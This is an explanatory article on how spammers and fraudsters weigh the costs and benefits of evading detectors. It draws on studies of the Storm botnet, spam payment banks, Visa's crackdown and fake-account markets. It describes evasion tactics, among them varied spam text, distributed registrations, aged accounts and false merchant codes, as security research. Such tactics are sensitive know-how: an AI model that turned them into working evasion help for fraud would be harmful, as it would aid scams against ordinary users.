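# How spammers and fraudsters decide whether to evade a detector

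## The claim that attackers weigh benefit against cost

A detector is a system that labels messages, accounts, web pages or payments as malicious or legitimate. Email providers use detectors against spam, security companies against phishing pages (fake login pages that collect passwords), social networks against fake accounts, and banks against stolen cards and hijacked accounts. Most detectors now use machine learning (a statistical model fitted to past examples), usually alongside hand-written rules, blocklists and human reviewers. Spammers and fraudsters make money when detectors fail. They can work to get past a detector, or they can send what they had already planned to send and accept that the detector will stop most of it. Computer scientists, economists and criminologists have each studied parts of this choice.

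A typical detector gives each item a score, such as an estimated probability that a message is spam, and acts on items that score above a threshold. A false positive (type I error) is a legitimate item that the detector labels malicious, such as an invoice sent to the junk folder or a traveller's own card being refused. A false negative (type II error) is a malicious item that the detector lets through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the operator can rarely eliminate both. Suppose a mail provider handles a million messages a day, 400,000 of them spam, and its detector misjudges 0.1% of the legitimate mail and 1% of the spam. Then 600 wanted messages go missing and 4,000 spam messages arrive. A stricter threshold would block more spam but also lose more wanted mail, which drives customers away. Providers therefore tolerate some spam, and a spammer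 who makes no special effort still gets a little through.

Evasion means getting a malicious item treated as legitimate, by any means. Every successful evasion is therefore a false negative, though many false negatives happen without anyone trying to cause them. Machine-learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, for inputs that an attacker alters to fool a trained model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by academics and industry practitioners, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) object to the narrow use. They would keep "evasion" for the attacker's goal, which an attacker can also reach by corrupting the data a model learns from or by ignoring the model altogether. By this definition, a spammer who gets an unchanged message past a filter by sending it from a hijacked account with a good reputation has evaded the filter.

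### The claim and its source

In the same position paper, Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers "operate with a cost/benefit mindset" and will try to evade a detector only "if they perceive the benefits to outweigh the costs". They use this claim to support a proposal that researchers should count costs when they describe an attacker. The word "only" makes a perceived net benefit a necessary condition for evasion, but leaves open whether attackers attempt evasion every time they see one. The word "perceive" means that the decision depends on the attacker's own estimate, which may be wrong. In a reply to a reviewer, they are a little more careful and describe "most (but not all)" spammers as economically rational, so it seems fair to read the claim as a generalisation with exceptions.

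Apruzzese and colleagues credit the idea that attackers weigh benefit against cost to Wilson and Kiy (2014). Their paper, *Some Fundamental Cybersecurity Concepts*, published in *IEEE Access*, starts from successful hacking attacks on commercial protection tools that people had touted as secure. The attacks were part of US Defense Department tests of software protection, which is meant to stop someone who already has a copy of a program from duplicating it, altering it, or taking it apart to see how it works. Hughes, in *Software Protection*, recounts that in December 2001 an Under Secretary of Defense ordered a Software Protection Initiative to keep adversaries from distributing and exploiting the department's application software. Chaboya (2007), in slides from the Air Force office that ran the initiative, titled *State of the Practice of Software Anti-Tamper*, gives its goal as protection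 from piracy and exploitation.

Wilson and Kiy draw four concepts from the broken products. They sort threats into three classes, divide a computing system into five layers, separate the payload (the thing worth protecting) from its protection, and list defensive tactics under the mnemonic "nine Ds". The concepts are meant to explain why users were wrong to trust the tools and to predict where a proposed protection is likely to fail.

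Engineers rate a vault door by the hours an expert needs to get through it, and they can rate a protected program in the same way. If the expected cost of breaking the protection exceeds what the program is worth, a thief who cares about money has no reason to start. Apruzzese and colleagues cite the article once for the statement that practical security is rooted in economics and once for the attacker's mindset.

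But software protection is very different from spam. Someone stealing a protected program works on one valuable object, perhaps for months, while a spammer makes millions of attempts that are each worth almost nothing. Government testers of protection tools are not in a thief's position either, since they do not live off what they extract. Wilson and Kiy's article can therefore support the claim with reasoning, but it cannot show that spammers or fraudsters behave that way. Evidence for that has to come from spam and fraud.

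The reasoning itself is older than either paper. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated the offender as a person who compares payoffs like anyone else. If an offence brings income Y, the offender gets caught with probability p, and the punishment is equivalent to a monetary loss f, then the expected utility of the offence is

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y),

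where U turns money into satisfaction. The person offends if this beats the alternatives. Raising either p or f can tip the balance.

The model leaves out the offender's own influence on p. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2004) complained that what violators do to avoid getting caught is half of law enforcement, but that the theory had largely ignored it. Criminologists have applied similar reasoning to online crime. A typical example, *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019), describes spammers who target as many people as possible because a few successes justify the effort. This reasoning concerns how spammers choose victims and explains little about how they decide whether to evade detection.

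### The claim as a rule

To test the claim one has to fix what counts as benefit and cost. Take an attacker who makes N attempts, where an attempt is one message, one account registration or one payment. The pass rate is the share of attempts that get past the detector: q0 without extra effort at evasion, q1 with it. An attempt that passes earns v on average. An attempt that the detector blocks costs L, the loss when caught, which may be a burned account, a frozen payment or some risk of arrest. Running the attack costs C in either case, and the extra evasion costs E in money, time and expertise. The attacker's expected profit is then

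without extra evasion: N[q0 · v − (1 − q0) · L] − C

with extra evasion: N[q1 · v − (1 − q1) · L] − C − E

Subtract the first line from the second and C drops out. Extra evasion pays if

**N(q1 − q0)(v + L) > E.**

The sum v + L appears because an attacker whose attempt passes instead of being blocked earns v and avoids L.

This inequality compares evading with not evading, and assumes that the attack goes ahead. For the attack to be worth making, the profit with evasion must also be above zero, which is what the attacker gets by doing nothing, and above the profit from the attacker's best alternative, such as an easier target, a different fraud or a legal job. So a method of evasion can bring in more than it costs even when the attack is still not worth making.

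A published example shows how the two conditions interact. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, assume what they call the rational attacker's paradigm: attackers stay away from unprofitable attacks, and among profitable ones they pick the best. In their illustration an attack costs $14,000 to prepare, succeeds with probability 0.1 and then yields $150,000. Expected penalties come to $2,000 after a success and $1,000 after a failure. The expected outcome is

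−14,000 + 0.1 × (150,000 − 2,000) − 0.9 × 1,000 = −$100,

so a rational attacker does not bother. Now suppose some extra effort would lift the chance of success from 10% to 11%. With v = $148,000 (the gain less the expected penalty), L = $1,000 and a single attempt, the improvement is worth 0.01 × 149,000 = $1,490. But the attacker starts $100 under water, and would therefore pay at most $1,390 for it.

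An attack can also be unprofitable for reasons unrelated to detection. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, a financially motivated attacker's average gain must exceed the average cost. The gain is averaged over failures as well as successes, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. Finding victims can be too expensive by itself. If one person in 10,000 is a viable victim and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker has to find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among viable victims than among everyone else. Better evasion does not help an attacker who cannot find such a trait.

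The same article argues that even the cheapest online attacks cost something. If an attack cost nothing, attackers would hit every target continuously, and the puzzle would be why there is so little spam. Setting up infrastructure costs something, and so does finding more victims after the first easy day. This seems right, but it shows only that costs are above zero, not whether they are large enough to determine if attackers evade a detector.

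#### How the scale of an attack changes the answer

Here is an invented case. A spammer plans 10 million messages. Better disguise would raise the pass rate from 1% to 3%, and each delivered message brings in $0.001 on average. (That would be the figure if one delivered message in 50,000 led to a sale on which the spammer cleared $50.) A blocked message costs nothing, so L = 0. The disguise delivers 200,000 additional messages, and

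10,000,000 × 0.02 × $0.001 = $200.

The spammer should pay at most $200 for the disguise, which would not buy much of a skilled programmer's time. With a billion messages, the same disguise against the same filter is worth $20,000, enough to pay for serious work, because the cost is spread over a hundred times as many attempts.

That conclusion depends on E being a one-off expense. Writing a tool that disguises every message is close to one; researching each victim in order to write a convincing personal letter is not. If evasion costs a fixed amount F plus an amount e for each attempt, the condition becomes

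(q1 − q0)(v + L) > e + F/N.

As the number of attempts N grows, the fixed cost per attempt, F/N, shrinks towards zero, but the additional cost of each attempt, e, stays the same. An evasion method therefore loses money at any volume if e exceeds the extra income per attempt. Mass spammers will probably favour tricks that a machine can repeat, while painstaking personal deception will probably appear where a single success pays well.

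N counts only the attempts that the attacker can make while the trick still works, which may be far fewer than the attempts planned. In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, bet that if attackers deployed most of the published attacks on machine-learning detectors at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and force the attackers to rewrite their tool. He also thought that computing the disguise cost little compared with engineering a tool whose output was varied enough to carry no obvious watermark. This is the judgement of one practitioner, whose company sells detectors. If he is right, researchers set E too low when they count only computing time, and N too high when they assume a trick keeps working.

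#### Why a heavier loss can produce more evasion

Apruzzese and colleagues write that security measures raise an attacker's costs either by demanding more resources or by making failure more damaging. The first raises E in the formula and the second raises L. A higher E makes evasion less attractive, whereas a higher L makes the attack as a whole less attractive but makes evasion more valuable to anyone who still attacks.

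In another invented case, a fraudster makes 1,000 payment attempts. Each success earns $10, the attack costs $1,000 to run, and spending $2,200 on evasion would raise the pass rate from 50% to 70%. These figures stay fixed while the loss when caught varies.

| Loss per blocked attempt | Profit without evasion | Profit with evasion | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4,000 | $3,800 | Attack, don't evade |
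| $2 | $3,000 | $3,200 | Attack and evade |
| $10 | −$1,000 | $800 | Attack and evade |
| $15 | −$3,500 | −$700 | Don't attack |

If a blocked attempt loses the fraudster nothing, evasion wastes money. Once the loss passes $1 per blocked attempt, evasion becomes the better choice, and at $10 the fraud is profitable only with evasion. The fraudster gives up at about $12.70, or sooner if a better option is available. If a defender raised the loss from zero to $2, evasion would increase and the defender might conclude that the penalty had backfired, even though the fraudster's profit would have fallen by $800.

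Economists of law enforcement have found similar effects. *Detection Avoidance* says that penalties for avoiding detection, such as those for obstructing justice, send a "mixed message" because they encourage offenders to do less to avoid detection but to hide more carefully whatever they still do. In Stanley's (1995) model, where an offender can commit several acts, raising the sanction within a certain range may increase crime, and deterrence may then require a sanction well above that range. How much this should worry a defender depends on how strongly offenders' avoidance efforts respond to sanctions. In Langlais's model in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, the highest possible fine is always the efficient one if avoidance responds more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity.

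For bulk spam, L is close to zero, so the complication hardly matters. It matters much more when an attempt uses up something the attacker had to buy or build, such as an aged account or a stolen card.

### What would count against the rule

The clearest counterexample to the claim would be an attacker who keeps paying for evasion that loses money, such as an experienced spammer who repeatedly buys a disguise that costs $1,000 per campaign and brings in $200. A single loss would prove little, because the claim is about expected gains, and an attacker can lose money on a bet that was worth making.

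Apruzzese and colleagues claim only that attackers who evade expect to profit, not that every attacker who could profit will evade. If spammers neglected a cheap and obviously profitable trick, that would not contradict this claim, but it would contradict the stronger claim that attackers evade whenever it is profitable. The distinction matters when researchers look for a sophisticated kind of evasion and do not find it. A common conclusion is that the technique costs more than it is worth, but attackers may instead never have heard of it.

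*Modelling the costs and benefits of Honeynets*, a study of decoy networks that defenders set up to watch intruders, offers a rival account. It assumes that most attacks cost about the same and that attackers usually choose an attack based on their skill and their sense of what might work, rather than on its cost. This is a modelling assumption with no measurements to support it. If it holds, attackers' methods should stay much the same when the cost of evasion or the value of a success changes, whereas the cost-benefit rule predicts that they should shift.

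The word "perceive" is the harder problem. Suppose the spammer with 10 million messages spends $150 on a disguise, believing it will raise the pass rate from 1% to 3%, for a gain of $200. If the rate rises only to 1.1%, the actual gain is $10. The purchase was a mistake, but the spammer still followed the rule because the expected gain exceeded the price. An observer who can choose the attacker's beliefs after the fact can make any purchase fit the rule.

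An attacker's choice can also depend on their attitude to risk. *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem* (2021) modelled attackers choosing between ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, and a keylogger, which secretly records what the victim types. A risk-averse attacker chose ransomware only if it was worth more than 64 times as much as the keylogger, while for a risk-seeking attacker the threshold was 16 times. The model valued ransomware at roughly 19 to 26 times as much as the keylogger, so the risk-seeking attacker would choose ransomware and the risk-averse attacker would choose the keylogger. An observer could therefore explain either choice as rational by assuming the matching attitude to risk, which can't be determined from server logs.

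Motives other than money pose the same difficulty. Buldas and colleagues propose assigning monetary values to goals such as spreading fear or winning recognition among hackers, which keeps the calculation simple. But if we conclude that a hacker who spends a month on a worthless target must have valued the glory at a month's wages, then v only restates what the hacker did.

One way to test the rule is to estimate each term from evidence other than the decision it is meant to explain, such as what sellers charge for accounts or disguise tools, what a campaign took in, and what share of messages arrived. Cost estimates are usually the weakest. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020), on people who fool biometric sensors with fakes, defines a rational attacker by the reward for success, the chance of detection, the cost of failure and the cost of the attack.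 But it sets the cost of the attack to zero for every method, because measuring it was outside the scope of the study. It also assumes that attackers learn the detection rates accurately, by trial and error and by consulting each other. That may hold for a spammer who sends millions of messages and tracks the sales, but it is much less plausible for someone who makes a few attempts and never learns why they failed.

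The other way to test the claim is to check whether evasion changes in the predicted direction, whatever attackers believe about the exact numbers. Evasion should generally become more common when campaigns grow, when each success earns more, or when a ready-made tool makes it cheaper. It should become rarer when a detector's operator closes loopholes quickly. These predictions can be proved wrong, which makes them useful, but confirming them would not show how attackers decide. Spammers who lose money eventually run out of it, while those who happened on a profitable method remain, so a population of attackers could behave much as if they weighed benefit against cost even if hardly any of them did.

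## Drug spam sent through the Storm botnet

In the spring of 2008, computer scientists in San Diego and Berkeley altered drug spam as it was being sent so that they could measure how much money it made. The spam came from Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers controlled remotely without their owners' knowledge. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) tracked about 470 million of Storm's messages from the address list to the point where a recipient tried to buy something. Earlier estimates had mostly been guesses. An IBM employee had put the income from Storm's spam at "millions and millions of dollars every day".

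The measurements in this line of research date from 2008 to 2012. Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against using their rates in any other context, so the figures are not a guide to present-day spam. They are still useful because they give independent estimates of several terms in the cost-benefit rule.

### Inside the botnet

Storm had three layers. A few master servers, probably run by the operators, issued orders. Worker bots, which made up most of the infected computers, requested work and sent the spam. Proxy bots relayed messages between the workers and the master servers. Storm's software made any newly infected computer a proxy if other machines could reach it from the internet, so the researchers infected eight of their own machines. During the experiment, 75,869 workers connected to these machines.

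Each order contained message templates, words and links to fill them in, and a list of email addresses. The researchers replaced the links with their own before the orders reached the workers. The workers sent the same spam to the same people, but anyone who clicked landed on a harmless copy of the advertised site. The researchers argued that this could only reduce harm, since Storm would have sent the messages anyway, with dangerous links.

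One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The researchers' copy of the site worked like the original up to the checkout button, which returned an error page. They counted each attempt to check out as a sale, though they could not tell whether the customer would have completed the purchase or had a valid card. Two other campaigns tried to spread Storm itself, disguised as software for viewing a greeting card. For these, the researchers' copy of the site offered a harmless program that reported back once and then quit.

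The researchers also added their own test accounts to the address lists to see which messages reached an inbox. They had to separate customers from security companies' automated crawlers, which made about 87% of the page requests to the pharmacy site.

### From sending to sale

| Stage | Pharmacy | Greeting card | April Fool card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
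| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases or installations | 28 | 316 | 225 |

About three quarters of the messages never reached a mail server that accepted them, for example because the address was invalid or the server refused mail from a blacklisted computer. The pharmacy campaign made one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The greeting-card campaign, which tricked people into installing a program, needed only about 265,000 messages per infection.

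The table has no row for messages that reached an inbox because the researchers did not know what filters each recipient had and could only report on their test accounts. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial Barracuda filter, on slightly more permissive settings than usual, let through about one in 760. These figures come from one campaign over a few weeks and are not a ranking of the filters.

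If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 pharmacy messages would have reached an inbox, and more than four in ten of those would have had to produce a visit to account for the recorded visits. That rate is implausibly high, so most visitors must have had weaker filters or looked in their junk folders. Kanich and colleagues did find many mail domains, individually small but considerable in total, that seemed to have no effective protection. Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States, which the researchers attributed mainly to differences in filtering and in users' education about spam. Storm's operators could therefore make sales without getting past a good filter.

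### Who could make a profit

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages sent. Spammers usually worked for an affiliate program, a business that ran the online pharmacy, took the payments, shipped the goods and paid them a commission on the sales they brought in. With a commission of half the sale price, the spammer would have earned $3.93 per million messages.

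Anecdotal reports put the price of rented spam delivery at a bit under $80 per million messages. At that price, the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 to send and earned about $1,400. The spammer would have spent almost $1,000 on delivery for each sale, to collect a commission of about $49. The cost of running the attack, C in the rule, would already have exceeded the income, so the spammer would have had no reason to consider paying for evasion.

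Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, but even if 40 were more typical, the commission would have been only $5.60 per million emails. Repeat orders wouldn't have covered the difference either, since they made up at most 30% of sales in later research on pharmacy programs, and rented delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to break even. The $80 delivery price is the least reliable number because it was hearsay, though it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

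Yet Storm kept sending drug spam. Kanich and colleagues inferred that the botnet's operators were advertising for themselves and paid only to develop and maintain the software, which the researchers guessed would cost about as much as two or three good programmers. They had some evidence for this. The pharmacy campaign used practically the same mix of addresses as the campaigns that spread Storm, which only the operators had reason to run. Addresses that Storm had harvested from infected computers also turned up in both, but not in the smaller campaigns, which Storm may have sent for paying clients.

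The researchers' proxies handled roughly 1.5% of Storm's worker machines. If the rest of the botnet performed similarly, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $9,500 on an active day, or $3.5 million a year if it ran every day, with half going to the spammers. That would be a decent income for a few programmers running their own botnet, but anyone renting one would lose money. The researchers concluded that spam was profitable only for a team that could do everything itself, and that margins might be thin enough for new defences to hurt the business.

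### Disguise at almost no cost per message

Filters that look for known spam text work best when every copy is the same. Storm's templates therefore contained instructions that worker bots followed to produce a different text for each recipient. According to Kanich and colleagues, content filters had forced spammers to develop this kind of software, just as address blacklists had pushed them towards botnets.

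In the rule, the software is a fixed cost, F, and the cost of disguising one more message, e, is practically nothing. In the Storm campaign, even if no message would have got through without variation, the disguise could have earned the spammers at most $3.93 per million messages. If e had been more than about four ten-thousandths of a cent, the disguise would have lost money, which rules out human labour.

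The fixed cost could be much larger. If Storm had sent pharmacy spam all year at the rate it did while active, it would have sent around 445 billion messages. If writing and updating the disguise software cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure), that would be 22 cents per million messages. A spammer with a hundredth of Storm's volume would spend $22 per million on the same software, more than five times the commission. Storm would earn $1.75 million a year in commissions, so the software would pay for itself if about 6% of sales depended on it.

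It is unknown whether varying the spam to evade filters earned more than it cost, because the researchers never sent unvaried spam for comparison. They therefore have no figure for q0, the pass rate without evasion. Given how widely providers filtered on content, it would be surprising if the variation had accounted for less than 6% of the difference.

Storm's operators lost little money when a worker was caught. A worker that sent spam soon landed on a blacklist, and most mail domains then accepted less from it, but it was cheap to replace. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues of the businesses behind spam, gives a price of roughly $200 per thousand infected computers in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia. Losing a worker therefore cost at most about 20 cents, spread over all the messages it had already sent.

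### How much the sellers took in

Twenty-eight sales are weak evidence about the trade as a whole. In 2011 Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, in *Show Me the Money*, estimated how many orders affiliate programs received. Most shop software numbers its orders consecutively, so a customer who buys twice can subtract the first number from the second to learn roughly how many orders the shop took in between. To check this, the researchers placed pairs of orders a few seconds apart. The order numbers were nearly always consecutive, except in one program, where they went up by two.

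Seven pharmacy programs received more than 82,000 orders a month, and three sellers of counterfeit software received more than 37,000. These counts are upper limits because shops also assigned numbers to orders that later failed. The researchers estimated revenue by multiplying the orders by an average price. They weighted that price by what customers seemed to buy and assumed that customers bought the smallest quantity on offer. By this estimate, the largest pharmacy program, EvaPharmacy, took in about $2.4 million a month. The ten programs together took in about $9.8 million a month, or almost $120 million a year, though some of their customers came through search engines rather than email.

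The researchers could compare the estimate with leaked accounts for one program, Rx-Promotion. The accounts showed $609,000 in card payments over 27 days in 2010, or $58 per order, compared with the researchers' estimate of $57. A match that close involves some luck, since errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out, but it makes a tenfold error very unlikely.

The accounts also allowed a rough estimate of how the money was divided. After refunds and processing fees, about 40% of what remained went to the advertisers, and the program kept $270,000 for drugs, administration and profit. An independent spammer who paid for a better disguise bore the whole cost but received less than half of the extra sales revenue, so he or she had less reason to invest in evasion than a business that did both the advertising and the selling.

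Rao and Reiley, in *The Economics of Spam* (2012), estimated that spam brought in about $200 million a year and cost everyone else about $20 billion. Spammers take account of the revenue but not of the costs to others, which are about a hundred times larger. The revenue also limits how much they can spend on evasion. Spammers and the shops behind them could not for long have spent more than $200 million a year in total, however many billions their opponents spent on filtering.

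### Three banks

Besides getting its messages delivered, a spam business needs web addresses, servers, goods and a way to take payment. Levchenko and colleagues asked which of these would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam, traced the sites behind them and made over 100 purchases. For 76 of these purchases, they learned which bank had received the money on the seller's behalf.

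Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. This percentage is based on the assumption that all sites in an affiliate program used the same bank, which was true for nearly all the test purchases.

The spam business could easily replace supplies such as domain names, which cost less than a dollar each in bulk, and rented servers, which could cost as little as $30 a month. Merchant accounts, which shops need in order to accept cards, were harder to replace because they took days or weeks to set up and few banks knowingly accepted such customers. Banks also held back part of a risky seller's revenue as security. With 10% held back for three to six months, a common arrangement, a program that took in $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 at stake if its bank closed the account.

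Better filters lower the pass rate, but a botnet owner can respond by sending more messages at almost no extra cost. Closing the shop's merchant account reduces v, the value per pass, to zero because customers cannot pay, and better disguise cannot make up for that. Filters still protect the people who use them, but a shop that cannot take payments has no reason to advertise to anyone.

### When the banks came under pressure

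Levchenko and colleagues' argument was untested until mid-2011, when Visa tightened its rules, classified online pharmacies as high-risk merchants and raised the fines for banks that served illegal sellers. Brand owners began to buy from the shops, identify the seller's bank and complain to the card network. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked 40 affiliate programs over two years through 429 successful test orders, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints.

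The accounts named in a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days, but the effects differed by trade. In November 2011 a large software company complained about the accounts of every major program selling counterfeit software, and it complained again whenever a program found a new bank. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, identified the company as Microsoft. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", OEM being the trade's name for counterfeit software, and a week later reported that all the programs had closed.

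That was an exaggeration. At least two programs kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that had complained, which worked because only a brand's owner could object to its misuse. This was also evasion, and they lost only one brand's sales.

The pharmacies were more resilient. Each time a merchant account went out of use, McCoy and colleagues recorded whether they could still buy from the program.

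| Share of closed accounts after which no purchase succeeded | After a complaint | Without a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy programs | 13% (4 of 32) | 18% (26 of 141) |
| Software programs | 38% (6 of 16) | 18% (8 of 44) |

The numbers are small, but they give no sign that complaints drove pharmacies out of business. Complaints did force programs to change banks, which happened in 69% of the cases with a complaint and about 45% of those without. With each move, a program could lose the money held back, sometimes more than $1 million, and sales while it looked for a new bank. Savage's verdict that the intervention worked "amazingly well" fits the software sellers, but for the pharmacies it made business more expensive.

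Krebs on Security (2012) reported on a forum post in which the manager of a pharmacy program told puzzled members that card payments had become so unreliable because of Visa's new program. An advertiser quoted by McCoy and colleagues complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

The pharmacies' response is some of the better evidence for the cost-benefit rule. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business. In 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacies' payments carried the correct code, because Visa imposed heavy fines for false ones and the correct code did little harm. Once Visa singled out the pharmacy codes for scrutiny, the correct code did more harm, and its use soon declined. In the last eight months that McCoy and colleagues covered in their 2012 paper, almost half of the payments had a false code, such as one for cosmetics or groceries, and in the last two months the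 share was closer to 70%. Evasion increased when the alternative got worse, as the rule predicts. But selection may explain part of the change. If the banks that insisted on correct codes dropped these customers first, the share of false codes would have risen even if no seller had changed its mind.

Pharmacies also began screening customers to catch investigators. Some telephoned first-time buyers, and others asked for a copy of a driving licence or a prescription. This screening was itself a form of detection, and it produced false positives. One advertiser reported that only about 10% of his orders still went through after his program started asking for photo identification. Several programs tried to avoid card payments, but the alternatives, including PayPal and Bitcoin, did not save the software sellers who turned to them. The screening also became more sophisticated. McCoy (2016) described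 payment processors that combined ordinary anti-fraud software with shared blacklists of suspected investigators, so that real orders could go through while test purchases failed.

Pressure on banks only affects spam that sells something. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the banks would not end spam, because much of it did not directly sell goods. Storm's greeting-card spam, for example, recruited new computers for the botnet, which required no card payments.

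## Fake accounts and layered spam defences on social networks

An email spammer needs little more than a list of addresses, but a spammer on a social network also needs an account. The network can check people when they register, monitor their activity and close their accounts at any time. Many spammers therefore buy accounts in bulk from merchants who specialise in registering them. Merchants cannot sell below cost for long, so the price of a fake account is roughly an upper limit on what it costs to get past the registration checks. The price is also a large part of L, the loss when caught, because the spammer has to replace every account the network closes.

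### What a fake Twitter account cost

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying fake Twitter accounts with Twitter's permission. They bought from 27 merchants, some with their own websites and others on spammers' forums or freelance marketplaces, and usually ordered 1,000 accounts at a time. By April 2013 they had bought 121,027 accounts at a median price of 4 cents each. Individual merchants' prices barely changed, and 70% of the orders arrived within a day. Twitter also gave the researchers its registration records, so they could see which checks the merchants had faced.

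If many registrations came from one internet address, Twitter asked for a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The merchants avoided most of these puzzles by spreading their registrations over thousands of addresses, probably those of infected computers. The largest merchant had about 22,000 addresses on a single day. When a puzzle did appear, 92% of their attempts failed, but each attempt cost so little that they kept trying.

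Email confirmation had a more visible effect. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, and those without one cost $30. The addresses themselves sold for around $5 per thousand, so the rest of the difference probably came from the work of answering the confirmation messages. Some of it may also reflect differences between the merchants who confirmed addresses and those who didn't, since the averages don't compare the same merchant's prices with and without confirmation.

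Twitter did not ask for a phone number, but many of the merchants selling Twitter accounts also sold Facebook accounts. These cost about 10 cents without a verified phone number and between 45 cents and $1.50 with one, or 4.5 to 15 times as much. Thomas and colleagues report a larger increase, of up to 150 times, because they compare phone-verified accounts on other services with unverified Twitter accounts. The researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so they could not check whether the Facebook accounts on offer were real.

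Merchants selling fake Twitter accounts could make them harder to detect with almost no effort by letting them age. Twitter would close a new account on weak signs of misuse but required stronger evidence against an older one, to avoid closing real users' accounts. Merchants therefore held accounts for a median of 31 days, and in one case for most of a year, and advertised their age to buyers. Waiting carried little risk, because Twitter eventually closed only 8% of the accounts that researchers bought and left unused.

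The risk varied between sellers. Twitter closed 5% of the unused accounts from merchants with their own websites, but 57% of those from sellers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr, who took less care to make their accounts hard to link. The Fiverr sellers were generally no cheaper, though they sold in smaller quantities. Some buyers evidently paid as much or more for accounts that were far more likely to be closed, which suggests they could not judge what they were buying. This is consistent with the cost-benefit rule, which concerns what an attacker expects, but it makes market prices an imperfect guide to how well an evasion method works.

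#### When Twitter closed the accounts

Thomas and colleagues used the accounts they had bought to build a classifier that recognised the merchants' habits, such as how their software composed names and how quickly it filled in the registration form, and it found several million accounts. In a typical month, these merchants registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later closed for spamming. The researchers estimated that the merchants earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in a year from Twitter accounts, far less than the tens of millions of dollars that the largest spam businesses took in.

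Twitter then closed an estimated 95% of the merchants' accounts, including those not yet sold. Right afterwards, the researchers ordered 14,067 accounts from the ten merchants who seemed to have the largest stocks, and 90% arrived already closed. Two weeks later, they ordered another 6,879, and 54% arrived closed.

The merchants hardly changed their prices, but spammers care about the price per working account. At a list price of 4 cents, a working account would have cost 40 cents after the closures, falling to about 9 cents within two weeks. A buyer who got the merchant to replace dead accounts would have paid less.

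Merchants could have made this recovery without learning to evade the classifier. Twitter had used it to clean up past registrations but had not yet built it into the registration process, so merchants could still register new accounts in the old way. As the rule would predict, they had changed their methods little during the previous months, while those methods still worked. Several merchants' registration patterns shifted at the same time, around October and January, probably because they used the same software or supplier, but otherwise the patterns stayed stable for long periods.

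### The price of a phone check today

Most large platforms now send new users a code by text message. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a *Science* paper from a Cambridge team, introduced an index of what it costs to get around this check on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The buyer gets the use of a phone number that can receive the code, not a finished account. The sellers run SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers. The averages below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

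| Country | Price per verification | Platform | Price per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X (formerly Twitter) | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

The *Methodology* of the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) puts the typical price of verifying an account at around 50 cents, but that figure means little when one country is sixty times as expensive as another. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". Whether they are depends on what the account is for. If a fraudster makes $100 from one account in 500, each account brings in 20 cents on average, so the fraudster can afford to pay 8 cents for a verification but not $1.02.

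Passing phone verification on TikTok, X and Meta costs no more than the 10 to 15 cents that Thomas and colleagues saw advertised for bulk phone verification in 2012 and 2013, but on WhatsApp and Telegram it costs several times as much. Japanese and Australian numbers are expensive because of SIM card prices and photo identification requirements, which social networks do not control. A spammer who does not need a local number can buy one from another country. By September 2025, after Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, vendors had withdrawn Russian numbers but still sold numbers from other countries. This is an example of displacement, in which attackers move to another target or method when one becomes more expensive.

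The Cambridge researchers also tried to verify US Facebook accounts with numbers they bought, and succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the kind of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms have learned to recognise and block them, whereas a number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any customer's. A spammer needs almost five tries per account with the first vendor and only slightly more than one with the second, so if the spammer has to pay for failed tries, the second vendor is worth about four times the price. It may be worth even more, because a platform can ban the internet address behind a failed registration.

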